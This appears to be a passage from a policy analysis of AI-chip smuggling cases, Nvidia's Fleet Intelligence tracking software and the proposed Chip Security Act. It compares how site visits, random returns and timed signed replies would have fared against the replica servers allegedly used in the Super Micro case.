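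Prosecutors say that the conspirators staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, for auditors to see in the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. They allegedly put some in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes.

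Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, write that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer. The Justice Department calls the December staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether the officer believed it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea doesn't prove what Liaw and Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The judge had set a court date of 2 November,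 according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Later that month, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

Super Micro itself is not a defendant, and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

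### Megaspeed and other diversions

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling to China, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which cites NBC News. Megaspeed says that it complies with export law and will cooperate. Infobae's account mentions no charges and no method, so it isn't yet clear which link of the trust chain failed, if any did.

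The Megaspeed case bears on who should verify where chips are. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. This doesn't show that Nvidia helped anyone smuggle chips, but a regulator would have good reason not to let Nvidia alone decide whether such a customer's chips were where they should be.

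In December 2025, prosecutors announced the first US conviction for smuggling AI technology. The owner of a Texas shell company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export more than $160 million of chips using other shell companies and falsified shipping documents (Click2Houston, *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China*, 2025). CyberScoop reported that money from China reached him through banks in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in California pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving "tens of millions of dollars" of chips (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026).

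Other cases are allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* describes an alleged plan to buy chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand. In a complaint against two people linked to ALX Solutions, the department cites messages on their phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade the law. In autumn 2026, prosecutors charged another Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

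| Case | Status | Method | Link it targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one has not appeared | Front company, false records, replica servers | 8 (registry) and 9 (verifier's decision) |
| Texas shell company | Guilty plea | Shell companies, false shipping documents | 8 |
| Thailand plan | Charges | Shipment through a third country | 8 |
| ALX Solutions | Complaint | Shipment through a third country | 8 |
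| Gigabyte rack in Shanghai | Traced by serial number | Moved after a legal delivery to Malaysia | 8 |
| Megaspeed | Criminal investigation | Unknown | Unknown |

BIS has no central chip registry yet, so invoices, leases and stickers are used for link 8. They are much easier to falsify than a signature.

### Why smugglers left the keys alone

No rule required the chips in these cases to prove where they were, so a smuggler would have gained nothing by extracting a GPU's identity key to forge signatures. False paperwork was the easiest way around the checks that existed. The cases don't show how hard it would be to evade location checks, so they don't justify dismissing cryptographic attacks and focusing on false paperwork instead.

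Some evidence also suggests that smugglers would adapt. In the Super Micro case, the alleged deception grew with the scrutiny. It began with false end-user records to get orders approved, added false leases and a friendly auditor once the compliance team asked questions, and then expanded to thousands of replicas and an impersonator. People who would go to that much trouble probably wouldn't give up because of a tracking program. Money wouldn't stop them either, since one per cent of the $510 million would be about 5,000 times what the TEE.fail researchers spent on their equipment.

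A smuggler would presumably try the easiest response first. Nobody has published a way to extract the identity key from a data-centre GPU, whereas anyone can claim that a server is still in its box. The alleged plot already depended on that claim. If BIS introduced timed, signed replies tomorrow, smugglers would probably start by making excuses for missing replies, filing false registry entries and using friendly auditors. Cryptographic attacks would become worthwhile only after BIS stopped accepting the excuses.

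Known cases are also a biased sample, since they include only people whom investigators noticed. This matters little for key theft today, because a stolen key has no use in smuggling. Once checks are compulsory, though, an owner who cloned keys successfully would be the least likely to be indicted, so a run of cases about forged paperwork would be weak evidence of how many keys had leaked.

### Fleet Intelligence

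Nvidia has begun to require such a check by contract. On 30 November 2026, it said that some overseas AI cloud providers would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their GPUs so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

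The 100,000 figure is evidence that the software works on a large scale, but not that it catches smugglers. Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips' performance, and made it optional. Anyone planning to smuggle GPUs was unlikely to opt in. Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could identify the country a chip was in, but did not say whether this would work against smuggling.

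Nvidia has described Fleet Intelligence as optional software that customers install and control. The new requirement makes it compulsory for some customers, but they still control the server it runs on. The agent can therefore help an honest operator monitor its tenants, as long as none of them takes over the host. If the administrator is dishonest, the reliability of the agent's reports depends entirely on what the GPU signs.

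If the GPU signs each timed reply with its own key, the administrator can only delay or block the reply. If the agent instead reads the chip's identity from the driver and reports it in an ordinary message, an administrator could change the message or run a modified agent. CBS News reports that the tool verifies identity and location but does not specify which design it uses. BIS should insist on the design in which the GPU signs each reply.

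Even the better design doesn't protect against an owner who can extract the key, or against Nvidia itself, whose servers do the timing. Company-1 allegedly pretended to be the end user of the servers. If only declared AI cloud companies have to use the tool, a front company can avoid the requirement by describing its business differently.

Nvidia's main sanction is presumably to stop selling to a customer that switches the agent off. This could work well against a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but it would do little to a front company set up for a few large orders. Transformer quotes Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the survey, on shell companies in Malaysia and elsewhere that relabel chips, ship them to China and disappear.

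### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 26 March 2026. In June, its House sponsor offered a revised text as an amendment to another bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to tell whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. The original bill allowed 180 days.

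The text lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other methods that can show "with significant confidence" that a chip hasn't been diverted.

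People, not chips, make the declarations that the bill calls "attestations". A US company has to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. That requirement would be much easier to meet for an American cloud company's own data centre in Malaysia than for a sale to Company-1.

More worryingly, an exporter could comply through site audits alone, the check that the replica servers were allegedly built to pass. The bill lets Commerce prevent this by requiring stricter mechanisms for riskier regions or buyers, but doesn't oblige it to.

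The text partly addresses silent chips. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted country, the final rule may require a report to BIS after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could also record each chip's location and current user, which would amount to link 8. Both powers are optional. Commerce could waive the whole requirement if it judged that the burden on US competitiveness was too great and that other export powers couldn't deal with rival foreign chips.

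The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a location feature that needs new hardware. The threat models lack an estimate of what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms "at-scale", and the amendment calls for one. Congress would receive it within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, and Huang's testimony to Congress that week could influence whether they tried. Infobae reports that the Senate was considering three chip-security measures for the defence bill.

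### Feasible for whom?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, as Infobae reported.

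Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, so his account alone is weak evidence. But Nvidia's later actions support him. A company can't easily argue that location checks are unworkable while requiring customers to use its own. The association may have a better case for other chip designers, which would also have to comply and might lack a comparable tool.

The complaint that chip tracking is untested is stronger than the complaint that it is unworkable. Nobody has published an attempt to fool either Fleet Intelligence or the H100 prototype, and a tool that works on 100,000 GPUs whose owners cooperate can still fail against one owner determined to evade it. The bill's one-year deadline leaves time for an adversarial test if Commerce starts early.

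Cost is a poor reason for delay. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees under the bill, at an average of $240,000 a year each and about $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. It lists audits, declarations and location trackers as possible mechanisms, but doesn't compare their costs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared the costs in September 2026 and found timed replies to be the cheapest of the bill's main options, according to MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considers timed replies the hardest option to evade, but that is true only if a missing reply has consequences.

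If the bill passes, it will help locate diverted chips but will not stop them from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That law would bring back the harder problem of an overt adversary who possesses the chip.

### Three checks against the replica servers

Avellar and Grunewald survey ten methods that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. They rate the effectiveness of on-site inspection, random return requests and timed replies as high, video inspections as medium, and checks of export documents as low. These ratings can be compared with what smugglers allegedly did in the Super Micro case.

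An on-site inspection can reveal that a server is missing, but a replica with the right sticker can fool an inspector who only reads serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the credentials of everyone present against a list submitted beforehand. If half the servers in the warehouse had been replicas, inspectors who switched on five at random would have had a 97% chance of picking at least one replica. A warehouse might not be able to power and cool an eight-GPU server at full load, but the server shouldn't need to run at full load to produce a signature.

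The inspector could also have visited the data centres named in the false leases. Seventeen thousand GPUs would draw between 12 and 20 megawatts at full load, depending on the model, and even half as many would need a substantial electricity supply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a building too small for the chips it supposedly holds is a warning sign even if the inspector has no list of serial numbers.

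A video walkthrough would probably have been less effective than a visit, because a good replica looks real on camera. A dishonest company might also replace the video with a synthetic feed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular server, but the useful instruction here would have been to turn the server on and obtain a signature.

Under a **random return request**, BIS picks a chip from its registry by serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Inspectors don't have to travel, and the short deadline makes it hard to fetch the chip from another country. Embassy staff could still accept a relabelled replica if they checked only the label, so they would need equipment to start the chip and verify its signature against the registry.

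With that equipment, a handful of requests should have exposed Company-1, which had allegedly sent thousands of servers to China. A smuggler might fly one GPU back from Shanghai in time to hand it to a local courier, but could not do this for fifty. The method is weaker against a small diversion, which random requests are more likely to miss, and against an owner who can claim that the requested chip is broken. It also conflicts with sealed enclosures, since somebody would have to open one to remove a GPU.

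**Timed replies** could not have come from the replicas, which contained no working GPU. But a real server in a box couldn't have replied either, and Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers in a warehouse. Without a deadline for the first reply, BIS would have seen thousands of chips that had not replied, with a plausible explanation. With a 60-day deadline, the servers sold in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, before Super Micro's August audit. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline too, perhaps because their data centre was still waiting for electricity, and Company-1 might have used the false leases to get an extension.

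| Method | Would the replicas have passed? | What the smugglers might have tried next |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Probably, given false records and leases | Nothing more |
| Visit, reading labels only | Probably | Nothing more |
| Visit, with a random sample switched on and signing | No | A friendly auditor, or a warehouse with no power |
| Video walkthrough, looking only | Probably | Synthetic video |
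| Random return, with a signature check | No | Flying chips back, or reporting them broken |
| Timed replies, no deadline | The silence would have had an excuse | Nothing more |
| Timed replies, with a deadline | No | False evidence of a construction delay |

Which method is cheapest depends on how often BIS checks each site. At the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $240,000 a year, an inspector who visited 40 sites a year would cost $6,000 per visit, before travel. Visiting 1,000 sites once a year would then cost $6 million, within Avellar and Grunewald's range of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network. Weekly visits to those sites would cost about $312 million a year, more than two-thirds of the $450 million that the administration requested for all of BIS in 2027. Landmarks, by contrast, can repeat their measurements for almost nothing, so CSET's ranking makes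 most sense for frequent checks.

Returns would be fairly cheap for owners. If each one took a GPU out of service for a week, 300 returns would take up nearly six GPU-years, worth about $58,000 if a GPU costs $30,000 and lasts three years. BIS could reduce this loss by lending replacements. The larger expense would be secure storage and trained staff at embassies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

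They recommend timed replies as a continuous first check, with video inspections for periodic confirmation and visits for high-risk exports or anything suspicious. They also cite a warning from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's past heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. An inspector in Company-1's warehouse would have had a similar problem, because the real servers were somewhere else. A timed challenge or a return request applies to a particular chip wherever it is, so BIS could have used either to choose which boxes to open.
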